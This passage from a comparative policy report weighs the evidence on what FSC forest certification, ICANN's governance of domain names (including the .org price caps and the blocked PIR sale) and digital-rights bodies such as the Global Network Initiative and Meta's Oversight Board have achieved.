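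These estimates are statistically firmer than the one for forest cover, but the measurements are crude. They come from village leaders' answers to a government census, and a village with one sick person counts the same as a village with fifty. The drop of 32 points therefore does not mean that a third fewer people fell ill. Air pollution fell even though the number of forest fires did not change significantly, and the researchers could not test their guess that the fires had become less intense. Certification had no significant effect on street lights or health centres.

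None of the studies with before-and-after data measured wages, injuries or workers' housing, though earlier fieldwork in the Congo Basin reported social benefits from certification. The scheme may plausibly have done more for workers than for tree cover, given what auditors tend to ask for (see below), but the evidence is thin.

| Outcome | Place and source | Estimated effect of certification | Strength of the evidence |
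|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | Chile, Heilmayr and Lambin | 0.87 points a year less conversion under FSC alone | Fairly strong |
| Forest cover | Indonesia, Miteva and colleagues | 5 points less loss | Weak, significant only at the 10% level |
| Forest cover | Mexico, Blackman and colleagues | None detected | Rules out large cuts, not small ones |
| Forest cover | Cameroon, Panlasigui and colleagues | None detected overall | Little forest loss to prevent |
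| Wildlife | Gabon and Republic of Congo, Zwerts and colleagues | More mammals, especially large ones | Clear gap, but no data from before certification |
| Habitat | Sweden, felling inspections | None detected | Good measurements, small owners only |
| Communities | Indonesia, Miteva and colleagues | Fewer villages reporting illness and pollution | Significant, but crude measures and four concessions |
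| Workers | Congo Basin, earlier fieldwork | Some benefits | Weak, no before-and-after data |

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that well-run forests get certified first and have little left to fix. This happened in Mexico, where early promoters of FSC concentrated on communities that already managed their forests well. The corrections auditors required also give some idea of how much applicants had to change. Blackman and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,000 such demands to 35 Mexican forests. Most concerned minor procedural matters, and the demands overall dealt more with social, economic and legal issues than with environmental changes on the ground.

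A 2005 review of 129 forests in 21 countries was more encouraging. It found that most of the certification demands called for substantive changes on the ground, though its publisher, the Rainforest Alliance, ran the certification programme under review. Self-selection can't explain all of the improvement in certified forests. FSC-certified plantation owners in Chile had also cleared less forest than other owners before they joined, but they still improved more than the owners they were matched with.

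The rate of clearing without certification probably matters more. Chilean companies were converting over 2% of their natural forest a year, roughly 20 times the rate of clearing in the Mexican sample and about 70 times the rate of loss in Cameroon's uncertified concessions. Kalimantan was also a deforestation hotspot. So researchers found less forest loss only in the two places that had a lot of loss to prevent. That's only four places, though, and Sweden doesn't fit the pattern, because owners there had plenty of damage to avoid and certification made no visible difference.

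The effect of certification also depends on who clears the forest. In Chile, the certificate holders themselves were felling natural forest to plant pine and eucalyptus, which the standard prohibited and satellite images could show. Elsewhere, much of the clearing is done by farmers, who aren't bound by a timber certificate.

Logging companies may try to keep farmers out of their concessions even without a certificate. Panlasigui and colleagues found that Cameroon's uncertified concessions lost 0.13 percentage points less forest a year than comparable land outside, perhaps because the companies were guarding timber they had the right to cut. Certification could only reduce the loss that remained.

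### Firms that never join

According to *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026), FSC and PEFC certificates together covered about 10% of the world's forests by 2019. Even a scheme that worked perfectly on its members' land could therefore leave most forests unchanged. The paper also compared countries from 2013 to 2023 and found no sign that those with more certified forest lost less forest.

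This is poor evidence about what happens inside certified forests. If 10% of a country's forest is certified and loss there falls by a fifth, national loss falls by 2%, which would be very hard to detect among changes in farming, timber prices and government policy. The satellite data also count a clear-cut as forest loss even if the owner replants it. Taylor and colleagues accept that losses might have been larger without certification. Their result does show that any local effect of certification is too small to be visible in national totals.

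Part of the reason is where the certified forests are. In 2023, North America and northern Europe together had about 89 million hectares of FSC-certified forest, and South America had 16 million. But South America lost about 44 million hectares of forest to causes other than fire over the study period, more than any other region.

Voluntary certification could have prevented only a small share of Indonesia's deforestation in the 2000s. Miteva and colleagues report that logging concessions accounted for 12.8% of the country's deforestation between 2000 and 2010, and that FSC certificates covered about 4.1% of the area designated for logging in 2008. If certification had stopped all forest loss on that 4.1%, and those concessions would otherwise have lost forest at the average rate for logging concessions, it would have prevented about 0.5% of national deforestation.

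Clearing may also move to companies outside the scheme if buyers shift their orders. Heilmayr and Lambin looked for this in Chile and found no extra conversion on uncertified land close to certified properties. A cross-country study by Yamamoto and Matsumoto, which Taylor and colleagues describe, did find signs that forest loss had moved to uncertified areas. Both findings could be right, because the Chilean test would miss orders that moved to another region or country. Companies also don't need a certificate if their customers don't ask for one. Panlasigui and colleagues expected Asian markets to take most of Cameroon's growing timber output, which would make European buyers' preferences less important.

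In Chile, public pressure also brought in companies that would not have volunteered. FSC attracted owners who had cleared relatively little, while the Joint Solutions Project covered some of the heaviest clearers, because campaigners had chosen them as targets and advertised against them in the New York Times. On properties in no other scheme, the project reduced conversion by about 0.5 points a year, less than FSC did on its members' land. But the industry was concentrated, and once a third company had signed in 2007, the participants owned 64% of the country's plantations. Their agreement also barred them from encouraging other landowners to clear forest.

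## What has ICANN achieved in running internet names, and for whom?

No company can sell names ending in .org or .shop without a contract that leads back to ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California. This gives ICANN much more leverage than FSC, whose label the paper companies APP and APRIL could do without. ICANN has used its leverage fairly well to keep the naming system working and to open the retail market, but has used it much less to control abuse or wholesale prices.

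### From the root to the registrant

The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another on the internet. Suppose someone types riverclean.org, a charity's domain name, into a browser. Unless a nearby machine has already stored the answer, the computer looking up the name queries a root server to find out which machines handle .org. One of those machines directs it to the charity's name server, which supplies the address.

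The root servers all use the same short file, the root zone. It lists every top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .org) and the servers responsible for each one. If a top-level domain is missing from the file, almost nobody can reach the names under it. Anyone can publish a rival root, and several people have, but its names work only for users who set up their computers to use it.

ICANN turns this technical fact into power over companies through a chain of contracts. For each generic top-level domain, it signs an agreement with one registry, which keeps the master list of names and sells them wholesale. Registrars such as Namecheap and GoDaddy need ICANN accreditation to sell the names to the public. The customer, called the registrant, has a contract only with the registrar, but ICANN requires registrars to include certain terms in it. If a registry seriously breaks its agreement,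 ICANN can move the top-level domain to another operator. A registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer sell generic names.

Country-code domains such as .uk and .de are mostly outside this system. They account for more than a third of registered names, and most of their operators set their own prices and rules.

### Who makes the decisions

ICANN's board has 16 voting members. A nominating committee drawn from across the community picks eight. Three supporting organisations, for generic names, country codes and internet addresses, choose two each. A committee for individual users chooses one, and the chief executive has the remaining seat. Governments have no vote on the board but advise it through the Governmental Advisory Committee. The board needs 60% of its votes to reject the governments' consensus advice.

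Policy for generic domains starts in the Generic Names Supporting Organization, whose council has two houses. Registries and registrars sit in one, and business users, trademark owners, internet providers and non-commercial groups sit in the other. A policy needs a majority in both, so the companies that ICANN regulates can block a new rule, much as FSC's economic chamber can. But once the council and the board adopt a policy, it binds every registry and registrar, including those that voted against it. They can avoid it only by giving up the business.

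The contracts exclude some subjects from these policies, including the price of registry services. ICANN settles prices, if at all, in negotiations with each registry. It gets nearly all of its money from fees on registries and registrars, which gives the industry an opportunity to capture it.

The US Commerce Department picked ICANN to oversee domain names in November 1998, according to the 2016 survey *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting*. For years afterwards, changes to the root zone needed the department's approval. Its contract with ICANN expired on 1 October 2016, and new bylaws gave some of the oversight to the community.

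The three supporting organisations, the users' committee and the governments' committee now make up the Empowered Community, which ICANN's *Glossary* lists among its accountability mechanisms. They can remove directors, recall the whole board, and reject budgets and bylaw changes. Recalling the board requires the support of four of the five groups. However, they cannot approve or reject contracts with registries, which are among the most valuable things ICANN decides.

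### A stable root and a competitive retail market

The root has kept working throughout ICANN's existence. Attackers flooded the root servers with traffic in 2002, 2007 and 2015, but the system as a whole stayed available. In October 2018 ICANN replaced the cryptographic key that lets computers check whether root data are genuine. The change could have cut off users whose internet providers had not prepared for it, but it caused little disruption.

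ICANN deserves only part of the credit for keeping the root working. It is one of twelve organisations that run the root servers, and Verisign, the registry for .com, maintains the root zone file. Keeping the root working is also a coordination problem, so companies have good reasons to do it even without ICANN. The 2016 handover is a somewhat better test of ICANN itself. Opponents in the US Congress warned that it would let authoritarian governments take over the internet's naming system, and no government has done so in the ten years since.

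Ordinary users have probably gained most from competition among registrars. Until 1999, only Network Solutions sold .com, .net and .org names to the public, for $35 a year. ICANN accredited competitors, and a .com name now often costs less than half as much, even before adjusting for inflation. The US government had decided to open this market before it chose ICANN, so ICANN's role was mostly to carry out the reform. Competition is also limited to retail, because each top-level domain still has only one wholesale supplier, and an organisation that has used the same address for twenty years can't easily change it.

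### Trademark disputes

Since 1999, ICANN has required registrars to include the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy in their customers' contracts. To win a case, a trademark owner must show that a name is identical or confusingly similar to its mark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the registrant acquired and used it in bad faith. One or three outside panellists decide the case from written submissions. If the owner wins, the registrar cancels or transfers the name unless the registrant goes to court within ten business days.

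The World Intellectual Property Organization, the largest provider of these panels, received more than 6,000 complaints in 2023. Complainants win the great majority of decided cases. Critics say the panels favour trademark owners because the owners choose the provider, which gives providers a reason to please them. But many registrants never reply, and someone who registers a misspelling of a bank's name often has no defence, so the win rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the panels are biased.

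The policy makes it easier to recover a name from someone in another country, because the registrar can carry out the decision without help from a foreign court. It does less to deter people from registering such names, because the worst penalty under the policy is losing them. *The Landscape of Domain Name Typosquatting* suggested that the best protection may be for companies to buy misspellings of their own names in advance. It cited research which found that the owners of 344 of the 500 most visited websites had not done so.

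### Who wanted more top-level domains?

In 2012, when there were a few dozen generic top-level domains, ICANN invited applications for new ones, hoping to give registrants more choice. It received 1,930 applications, which had led to 1,241 new top-level domains by June 2026, according to CaptainDNS's *New gTLD 2026* (2026).

Halvorson, Der and colleagues (2015), in *From .academy to .zone*, used web, ownership and price data to sort names registered under new top-level domains by apparent use. Only about 15% looked like primary registrations, made for the owner's own website or service. The rest were speculative, promotional or defensive (bought by companies mainly to keep others from having them). Roughly half of the registries had not yet earned back their application fees.

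These were early results, but .science still had few real users by 2021. *Dot-Science Top Level Domain* (2021) found 13,900 names in use worldwide, of which 35.5% were parked (showing a placeholder or advertisements) and 38.7% returned an error. Only 16% had a primary function, and many of those sites were empty, unrelated to science or fraudulent. One domain can't represent more than a thousand others, some of which have found real users. Still, the expansion seems to have served registries and speculators first, while trademark owners paid to protect names they did not want.

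ICANN opened another round in 2026. By 17 November it had confirmed 1,610 applications, which break down as follows in CircleID's *ICANN Confirms 1,610 New gTLD Applications as Contention Falls Ahead of Evaluation*:

| Region | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 864 | 54% |
| Europe | 504 | 31% |
| Asia, Australia and Pacific | 215 | 13% |
| Africa | 16 | 1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 11 | 1% |

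The $227,000 base fee is one obvious reason for the imbalance. ICANN offered reductions of 75–85% to applicants who could not afford it, but only 50 of the confirmed applications came through that programme. Another 333 came from companies that want their own brand as a top-level domain. The most popular string in October was .agent, with 13 applicants including Google, Meta and OpenAI.

ICANN did fix one flaw in the 2012 round. In that round, applicants for the same string could pay one another to withdraw, so a company could profit from an application without running a domain. The 2026 rules forbid such payments. If the applicants can't resolve the conflict in a permitted way, ICANN holds an auction and, as Domain Incite points out, keeps the proceeds.

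### Cheap names and abuse

Low prices also help criminals, who need many names and soon discard them. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) counted 84,686 phishing domains under .top, 12.1% of its sample, when a .top name cost about a dollar. Attackers had registered 54,014 of these themselves, and the others belonged to websites they had broken into. *INFERMAL* (2025) cites an earlier comparison in which top-level domains that offered free names had 331 times more phishing domains than those that charged. ICANN had little say over the best-known free ones, such as .tk, because they were country codes, but it did approve .top.

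In April 2024 ICANN added abuse duties to its standard contracts. A registrar with actionable evidence that a customer is using a name for phishing, malware or botnets must promptly take appropriate action to stop or disrupt the abuse. Registries have a similar duty. The registries and registrars voted for these amendments, which is to their credit, but it also suggests that most of them found the terms acceptable. The contracts set no limit on the share of a registrar's names that may be abusive.

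A registrar can draw a large number of phishing reports before ICANN acts against it. In early 2026, ICANN sent a breach notice to MainReg, a registrar with about 30,000 names. MainReg had tripled in size in the year to September 2025. According to Domain Incite, ICANN's data indicated that people had reported about 48% of MainReg's names for phishing in November 2025.

Waiting for evidence about each name is also slow compared with the attacks. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.16 million attack domains and found that security tools had first seen 29.9% of them within a week of registration. Ten registrars handled 59.2% of the attack domains whose registrar was known. Namecheap, whose support for customers on prices is discussed below, ranked fourth. These are raw counts, so big registrars will rank high even if they are careful. Still, ICANN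 could reach most of those domains through its contracts with ten registrars. It is still unclear whether the 2024 duties have reduced abuse, because none of these figures can be compared with one from before the duties began.

### The .org price caps

In 2002 ICANN chose the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation, to run the registry for .org, which charities and campaign groups have long used. The society created the Public Interest Registry (PIR) to do this. PIR's 2013 contract capped the wholesale price at $8.25 for that year and allowed rises of up to 10% a year after that.

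ICANN's standard contract for the new top-level domains had no such price cap. The economist Dennis Carlton had advised ICANN in 2009 that price controls on new domains were unlikely to help consumers much. When the contracts for .org, .info and .biz came up for renewal, ICANN's staff proposed moving all three to the standard terms.

More than 4,000 people and organisations commented, and almost all objected. Many used an online template from the Internet Commerce Association, which represents domain investors, so the number overstates how many people had thought about it independently. But non-profits, international organisations and government agencies commented too. On 30 June 2019, ICANN signed the contracts without caps.

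The objectors were numerous and had a good argument. Carlton had based his advice partly on the assumption that the old domains would keep their price caps. A new charity can compare .org with hundreds of alternatives, but an established one that switched would have to abandon the address on its leaflets, in its supporters' inboxes and in every link to its site. ICANN did not deal with this in its public explanation.

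The details come from the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022), the ruling in a case Namecheap brought against ICANN. The panel found that the board had never formally voted on the change. Staff had briefed the board at workshops where nobody took minutes. A staff timeline had included a date for board approval, and in February 2019 a manager told the .biz registry that he had received the "all clear" on price caps. Neither side could identify an earlier renewal for an old top-level domain that the board had not approved. Years before, the board had tried to remove the caps but backed down after a public outcry.

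This is decent evidence for part of a charge of capture, because the decision fell short of the standard in ICANN's bylaws and the registries benefited. But there is no proof that the registries caused it. Notes from a staff meeting in December 2018 record that the three registries wanted to move to contracts without caps, but a board member testified that ICANN had wanted the old domains on the standard contract since 2013 and that the registries had declined. ICANN negotiated mostly by telephone and withheld nearly all of its internal documents as legally privileged, so the panel found almost no record of its reasoning. ICANN may simply have preferred one contract for everybody and paid too little attention to who would bear the cost.

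### The attempt to sell .org

On 13 November 2019, less than five months after the caps ended, the Internet Society announced that it would sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company with a $360 million loan to repay. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's chief executive until 2016, was advising Ethos. That made people suspicious, although nobody has shown that he influenced ICANN's handling of the caps or the sale.

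ICANN initially played down its role. Silicon UK's *ICANN Halts .Org Sale To Private Equity Group* reports that in December ICANN said it "does not have the authority" to act on the sale. But clause 7.5 of PIR's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN staff sent PIR a first set of questions about the deal that same month.

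To reassure .org users, Ethos and PIR offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a stewardship council with a veto over changes to policies on censorship and user data. ICANN's board was not convinced, partly because PIR's own board would have had to approve the council's members, and partly because ICANN would have had to enforce the promises.

California's attorney general supervises ICANN because it is a Californian non-profit. He subpoenaed it on 23 January 2020, and on 15 April he urged it to reject the sale and said he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The board refused consent on 30 April. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) cite PIR's debt, the loss of its non-profit status, Ethos's inexperience and its secrecy about its investors. Pennsylvania, where PIR is incorporated, had not yet approved the change in status.

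The contract clause allowed ICANN to refuse the sale, but the attorney general's letter was probably why it did. Public protest can't have been enough by itself, since thousands of objections had failed to save the price caps a year earlier. The board insisted that the letter alone did not determine the outcome, and ICANN's earlier questions to PIR show that it already had concerns about the deal. But ICANN had agreed to extend its deadline four times before the letter arrived. It agreed to a fifth extension the next day and refused consent two weeks later. Without the letter, it might well have approved the sale with conditions.

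The president of the Internet Society, the seller, complained that ICANN had taken too long and had stretched its role (CircleID, 2020). Ethos, the buyer, called the decision a "dangerous precedent", according to Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*. They had a point about the process, since it is odd for one US state to have this much influence over a worldwide resource. But the powers the community gained in 2016 gave it no vote on the contract, and the US Commerce Department had given up its general oversight, which left California's charity law as the government backstop.

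### What a claimant gets for winning

People who think ICANN has broken its own rules can bring an Independent Review Process. An outside panel, normally of three arbitrators, decides whether ICANN violated its bylaws or articles of incorporation. The process predates the 2016 transition, but the new bylaws were supposed to strengthen it. Claimants have won several of the best-known cases:

| Case | Who won | What happened next |
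|---|---|---|
| .xxx, 2010 | ICM Registry, the applicant | ICANN approved the domain in 2011 |
| .africa, 2015 | DotConnectAfrica, one of two applicants | ICANN resumed its evaluation, rejected it and gave the domain to its rival |
| .amazon, 2017 | Amazon, the applicant | ICANN reconsidered and eventually let Amazon have the domain |
| Price caps, 2022 | Namecheap, on most of its main points | ICANN reviewed the contracts and left them unchanged |

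ICANN's review process can change a decision even when governments object. ICM Registry applied to run .xxx as a domain for pornography. The board agreed in 2005 to negotiate a contract, then rejected the application in 2007 after governments objected. A review panel held by two to one that ICANN had not applied its documented policy neutrally and fairly. The ruling was advisory, but ICANN followed it even though the governments' committee still had objections.

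DotConnectAfrica won its case before the panel but did not get the .africa domain. It was competing with a South African registry that had the African Union's support, and ICANN stopped its application in 2013 on advice from the governments' committee. In July 2015, the panel found that ICANN had violated its own rules and recommended that the application proceed. The application resumed but failed because it lacked the required support from African governments. The South African registry's .africa domain went live in 2017.

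Sophia Bekele, the founder of DotConnectAfrica, which was a party to the dispute, argues in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* that claimants win and still get no remedy. She also alleges staff misconduct, but no court has ruled on it because a Californian court stopped her later lawsuit on procedural grounds. Her other examples include a company that she says won its case and $235,000 in fees but did not get .inc, .llc or .llp. Her complaint about remedies is well founded in several cases, including her own, but it doesn't follow that DotConnectAfrica should have received .africa. The panel faulted how ICANN had treated the application, which could also have failed a fair evaluation.

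The price-cap case, in which Namecheap sought to have the caps restored, shows most clearly why winning may change so little. In December 2022 the panel declared that ICANN had failed to act transparently on .org and .info, had let staff make a decision that belonged to the board, and had skipped the procedures meant to protect the public interest. It rejected the discrimination claim and held that the complaint about .biz came too late.

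But the panel could not restore the caps. Under the bylaws, it may "declare" a violation but only "recommend" what ICANN should do about it. The 2016 amendments promised that all panel decisions would bind ICANN, but also let the board "affirm or reject" compliance. The panel admitted that these clauses were hard to reconcile, and applied the usual rule that a specific clause overrides a general one. Its main recommendation was that the board study whether caps were in the public interest, with an economist's help if it wished.

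ICANN hired the economist Gregory Leonard, who concluded that neither .org nor .info had substantial and lasting market power. According to ICANN's (2024) summary of his work, PIR had not raised the price of .org in the four years since the caps ended, and .info's price had risen by no more than the old formula would have allowed. Namecheap replied that the registries were probably waiting for the litigation to end, and complained that Leonard had not estimated how customers would respond to higher prices, the usual way to measure market power. On 10 November 2024 the board resolved to keep the contracts as they were, according to BTW Media.

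Namecheap then went to court. A Californian judge confirmed the panel's ruling in February 2025, and Namecheap (2025) asked for an order making ICANN follow the recommendations. The court refused to force ICANN into price talks with the registries (Murphy, 2025, *Namecheap loses attempt to bring back .org price caps*). Namecheap dropped a second review case that November in a letter from its lawyer (Petillion, 2025).

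It had at least obtained a formal board decision with published reasons, more than five years after it should have had one. ICANN also had to cover about $856,000 in panel and administrative costs, though each side paid its own lawyers. Few charities with a .org address could have afforded to bring the case.

So far, .org users have lost little. Murphy (2026), in *Namecheap abandons fight for .org price caps*, notes that PIR still had not raised its price, while the for-profit owner of .info had raised its price from $10.84 in 2019 to $19. The old cap of 10% a year might have allowed nearly all of that 75% rise, since six increases of 10% would have brought .info to about $19.20. Leonard argued for leaving .org uncapped partly on the grounds that PIR is a non-profit whose stated goals rule out excessive prices, and PIR is still a non-profit because ICANN refused the sale.

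## Have digital rights bodies changed what technology companies do?

A technology company that leaves the Global Network Initiative (GNI) loses no contract and probably few customers, so GNI has much less leverage than ICANN and less than even FSC. Meta's Oversight Board has somewhat more leverage than GNI, but only because Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts. Both bodies have improved company procedures, and the Oversight Board has also changed some of Meta's rules. There is no clear public case of either body stopping a company from doing something it badly wanted to do.

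### A code written after China

In 2004 Yahoo's Chinese business helped the police identify the journalist Shi Tao by giving them account information, and a court later sentenced him to ten years in prison. Microsoft took down a prominent Chinese journalist's blog at the end of 2005, and Google launched a censored search engine for China a few weeks later. After a hostile hearing in the US Congress, the three companies began negotiating a code of conduct with human rights groups, academics and investors. They launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with 22 founding members (Aung 2025, *Enhancing Participation and Improving the Mechanics of Assessment*), and it now has 125 (Anjum 2026, *GNI Releases 2025 Annual Report*).

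The Global Network Initiative's principles cover what a company does when a government demands user data, content removal or a network shutdown. Its *Assessment FAQ* says companies should obey the law wherever they operate. Where that law falls short of international human rights standards, they should "avoid, minimize, or otherwise address" the harm.

Suppose a government orders a mobile operator to cut off the internet in a province before an election. Under GNI's guidelines, the operator should ask for a written order that states its legal basis, interpret the order as narrowly as possible (perhaps by cutting off one district instead of the whole province) and consider going to court. If it loses, or decides not to sue, it can cut off the province and still comply with the principles. The guidelines state that challenging every bad order is neither practical nor desirable.

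Compliance is very hard to judge from outside the company, because a province loses service whether the operator fought the shutdown order for a week or gave in within an hour. Someone has to examine how the company handled the order internally.

### Who checks, and what they may see

Auditors, which GNI calls assessors, examine each member company every two or three years. The company picks its auditor from a pool that GNI accredits and negotiates the fee. In the 2021/22 cycle, 11 companies chose six organisations between them, including Deloitte and several law firms. The people who did the work may not take a job with the company, or advise it on GNI matters, for the next 12 months. That rule deals with one conflict of interest, but an auditor may still want the company to choose it again. The controlled evidence on this problem, discussed below, comes from other industries.

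The auditor reviews the company's policies and then about eight case studies, such as a police request for a user's messages. Non-company members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) suggest cases, and the auditor must explain in its report why any of them were left out, but the company and the auditor agree on the final list. According to GNI's *The GNI Principles at Work* (2023), 68 of the 88 cases in 2021/22 reflected such suggestions. This is a strength, because campaigners can direct the auditor to the episodes that worry them most. But a company may receive thousands of government requests in the assessment period, so eight cases can't show how it usually behaves. GNI acknowledges this, and its assessments do not judge how a company handled any individual case.

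The company also has a lot of control over the report. Under the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Assessment Toolkit* (2024), it may write the first draft of most sections, which the auditor must then verify. It gets two chances to correct errors and remove confidential material. It may also withhold documents to protect legal privilege, users' privacy, contracts or its competitive position. The auditor must state whether it saw enough to do the job, and in 2021/22 every auditor said it had. However, GNI acknowledged in its *Public report on the independent assessment process for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo* (2014) that claims of attorney-client privilege had limited the first auditors' access.

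Some events fall between assessments. For companies that GNI had assessed before, the current cycle leaves out a period of either six or twelve months starting in October 2021, and auditors may use cases from that gap only by exception. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began during that time. Telenor's network in Myanmar also came under new ownership then. The Norwegian company sold the network, along with its customers' records, to buyers that included a local firm with reported military links.

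A task force of Global Network Initiative (GNI) members now reviews each report on a company first, and the board makes the final decision. GNI's *Governance Charter* provides for up to 13 board members: six from companies, three from NGOs, two academics, one investor and an independent chair. To find a company compliant, place it under special review or expel it, the board needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members and at least half of each group.

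With every seat filled and nobody recused, a two-thirds majority is nine votes. If all seven non-company members and two company members vote for an expulsion, they reach nine, but the motion fails because only a third of the company members support it. Four company members can therefore block an expulsion that everyone else wants. Similarly, two of the three NGO members can block a finding of compliance, and the only investor member can block either. Denying a company a finding of compliance carries no penalty by itself. Putting the company under special review would take a second large majority of the board, including half of the company members.

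### Nobody is known to have failed

GNI completed 30 assessments in its first four cycles and another six in 2025. No company is known to have failed one. If a company did fail, the board could require corrective steps, then order a special review, and finally expel the company, which could reapply after two years.

The standard partly explains this record. GNI asks only that a company try in good faith to follow the principles and improve over time, so a company with serious problems could meet it. BT, the British telecoms group, met the standard at its first independent assessment, when there was no earlier one to measure improvement against.

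Selection probably matters too, since companies that would struggle to pass can stay out, and members can leave. Media Rights Agenda's *GNI Publishes Assessment Report of Member Companies* lists Millicom and Telefónica among the 11 companies in the 2018/19 cycle, but neither was among the 11 in 2021/22. BT and Vodafone took part in 2021/22 but were not on the list for the next cycle. Nothing public suggests that any of them was avoiding a bad result, but so little is published that outsiders would have trouble telling if one was.

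Each company can exclude any non-public information from GNI's public account. It must report on its own assessment, but in any format it chooses. A user who complains to GNI about a member is unlikely to get an independent answer because, under its charter, GNI will forward such complaints to the company until it sets up its own procedure.

### The orders nobody could mention

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about the agency's access to data held by Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and others. That October the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had helped to found GNI, resigned from it. The group did not accuse the companies of lying, but said the law had blocked them from sharing crucial information about US surveillance with GNI's other members (Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2013). It said it could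 no longer sign joint statements that depended on what those companies said about their own systems.

Three months later GNI published its first assessments, which found that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were making good-faith efforts.

Secrecy can hide both good and bad conduct by companies. In 2007 and 2008, before the Global Network Initiative (GNI) existed, Yahoo fought a demand for user data in the secret US surveillance court. It lost, after the government threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and most of the details stayed secret until 2014. GNI found Yahoo compliant in its 2015/16 report. Soon afterwards, in October 2016, the journalist Joseph Menn reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search its customers' incoming email for US intelligence, and had decided not to contest the order. Yahoo called Menn's report misleading.

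If Menn's account is right, the assessment missed perhaps the most serious event of its period. The assessors could hardly have found it, because the law usually forbids companies to show such orders to auditors. In its 2023 report, GNI still listed secret US surveillance orders and national security letters among the things some members are not allowed to disclose. A passing grade is therefore least informative about a company's dealings with US intelligence agencies, where many users would most want reassurance.

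GNI could not change the law by itself. In November 2013 it joined companies and campaigners in asking Congress to reform surveillance (Global Network Initiative, *Civil Society Groups and Tech Companies Call for Surveillance Reform*, 2013). This was sensible, but it did not make assessments any more credible in the meantime.

Like the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a centre at New York University left GNI. *Why We're Leaving the Global Network Initiative* (Labowitz and Posner, 2016) announced the centre's withdrawal over the terms on which GNI had admitted seven telecoms companies as observers, and over GNI's general direction. GNI does not assess observers, but all seven companies later became full members, and auditors examined them in the 2018/19 cycle.

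### The case for quiet scrutiny

GNI's defenders argue that companies would never discuss their hardest cases in public. An operator with employees in an authoritarian country may not want the government there to read how the operator stalled the last order, because the tactic would stop working and the government might arrest someone. In a closed meeting, campaigners can at least hear some of the details and question the company about them. This argument seems right for some cases, but it does not explain why a company needs such wide discretion over what the public learns.

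The findings that GNI does publish are mostly about procedure. In 2021/22 all 11 companies had a human rights function under senior direction and policies for challenging improper demands. Anjum (2026), in *Insights from the 2025 GNI Public Assessment Report*, describes the latest six assessments:

| Company | What the assessment described | What it recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Human rights lawyers must review high-risk government demands | None reported |
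| Google | Human rights council now part of its main compliance council | None reported |
| Meta | Two top executives share oversight, with escalation up to the chief executive | None reported |
| Zoom | Systematic handling of government requests | Create a dedicated human rights function under a senior director |
| MTN | A practical digital rights playbook | Simplify it for regional staff who aren't experts |
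| Wikimedia Foundation | Reliance on its volunteer communities | Write standard protocols for government demands |

The specific recommendations to the three newcomers suggest that auditors do find gaps. A playbook is of little use if regional staff can't follow it when a soldier brings an order to their office. But the published findings don't show how many demands any company refused, or whether fewer people lost their privacy as a result.

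It is also unclear how much of this GNI caused. Google began publishing counts of government requests in 2010, while it was a member, and these reports later became standard in the industry. But Twitter started in 2012 and Apple in 2013, and neither belonged to GNI. The Snowden leaks put pressure on companies whether or not they were members. European law now requires large platforms to assess some of the same risks, and Google has built those requirements into processes that GNI's principles had already influenced. GNI has most plausibly made a difference at companies like Zoom, which joined without a dedicated human rights team, but even there the evidence comes from GNI itself.

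### Scores without permission

Ranking Digital Rights takes nearly the opposite approach. Rebecca MacKinnon, a former journalist who had helped found GNI, started this research programme in 2013. It scores companies on what they publish about their free expression and privacy policies. Companies can comment on draft results but can't opt out.

Ranking Digital Rights' first index, in 2015, covered 16 internet and telecoms companies. Google scored highest, at 65%, and only six companies reached 50%. In the 2020 index, which used a longer list of questions, the top score was 53%. These verdicts are much harsher than GNI's on some of the same companies, but Ranking Digital Rights assesses how much a company has publicly committed to and disclosed, while GNI assesses whether it is trying to follow a particular set of principles.

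Anyone can check a score against the documents it cites, and a company can't improve its result by choosing a friendlier auditor. But public documents may not describe what a company does. A company that publishes an excellent policy will score well even if it ignores that policy, and it gets no credit for quietly fighting an illegal order. Neither method would have revealed the email scanning that Menn reported.

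GNI's members have tended to do better than other companies on governance in these rankings. Part of the gap exists because companies received credit for joining a body such as GNI, so the gap isn't independent confirmation that membership works. Careful companies may also be more likely to join.

Ranking Digital Rights can't penalise companies, so it depends on investors, journalists and campaigners to use its scores. Investors can get results. Apple, which has stayed outside GNI, published its first human rights policy in 2020, a few months after about 40% of shareholder votes backed a resolution on freedom of expression. Ranking Digital Rights had criticised Apple's disclosure for years, but a campaign group proposed the resolution after a dispute over apps that Apple had removed in China, so the rankings probably don't deserve most of the credit.

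### A court for single posts

In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, proposed an outside body to review the company's decisions on posts, and the Oversight Board started taking cases in 2020. It is closer to a court than to a multistakeholder body, because its members, who are lawyers, journalists, academics and former politicians, sit as individuals, and Meta has no vote.

Meta had a large say in who first sat on the Oversight Board. The company picked four co-chairs and chose the other early members with them. Since then, the board has selected candidates itself, and the trustees who control its money formally appoint them. The trustees can remove members for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they rule.

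Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to take a case, and Meta can refer cases too. A five-member panel drafts a decision, and the full board approves it by majority. Meta must then restore or remove the post within seven days, unless that would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies. Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it may reject the recommendations.

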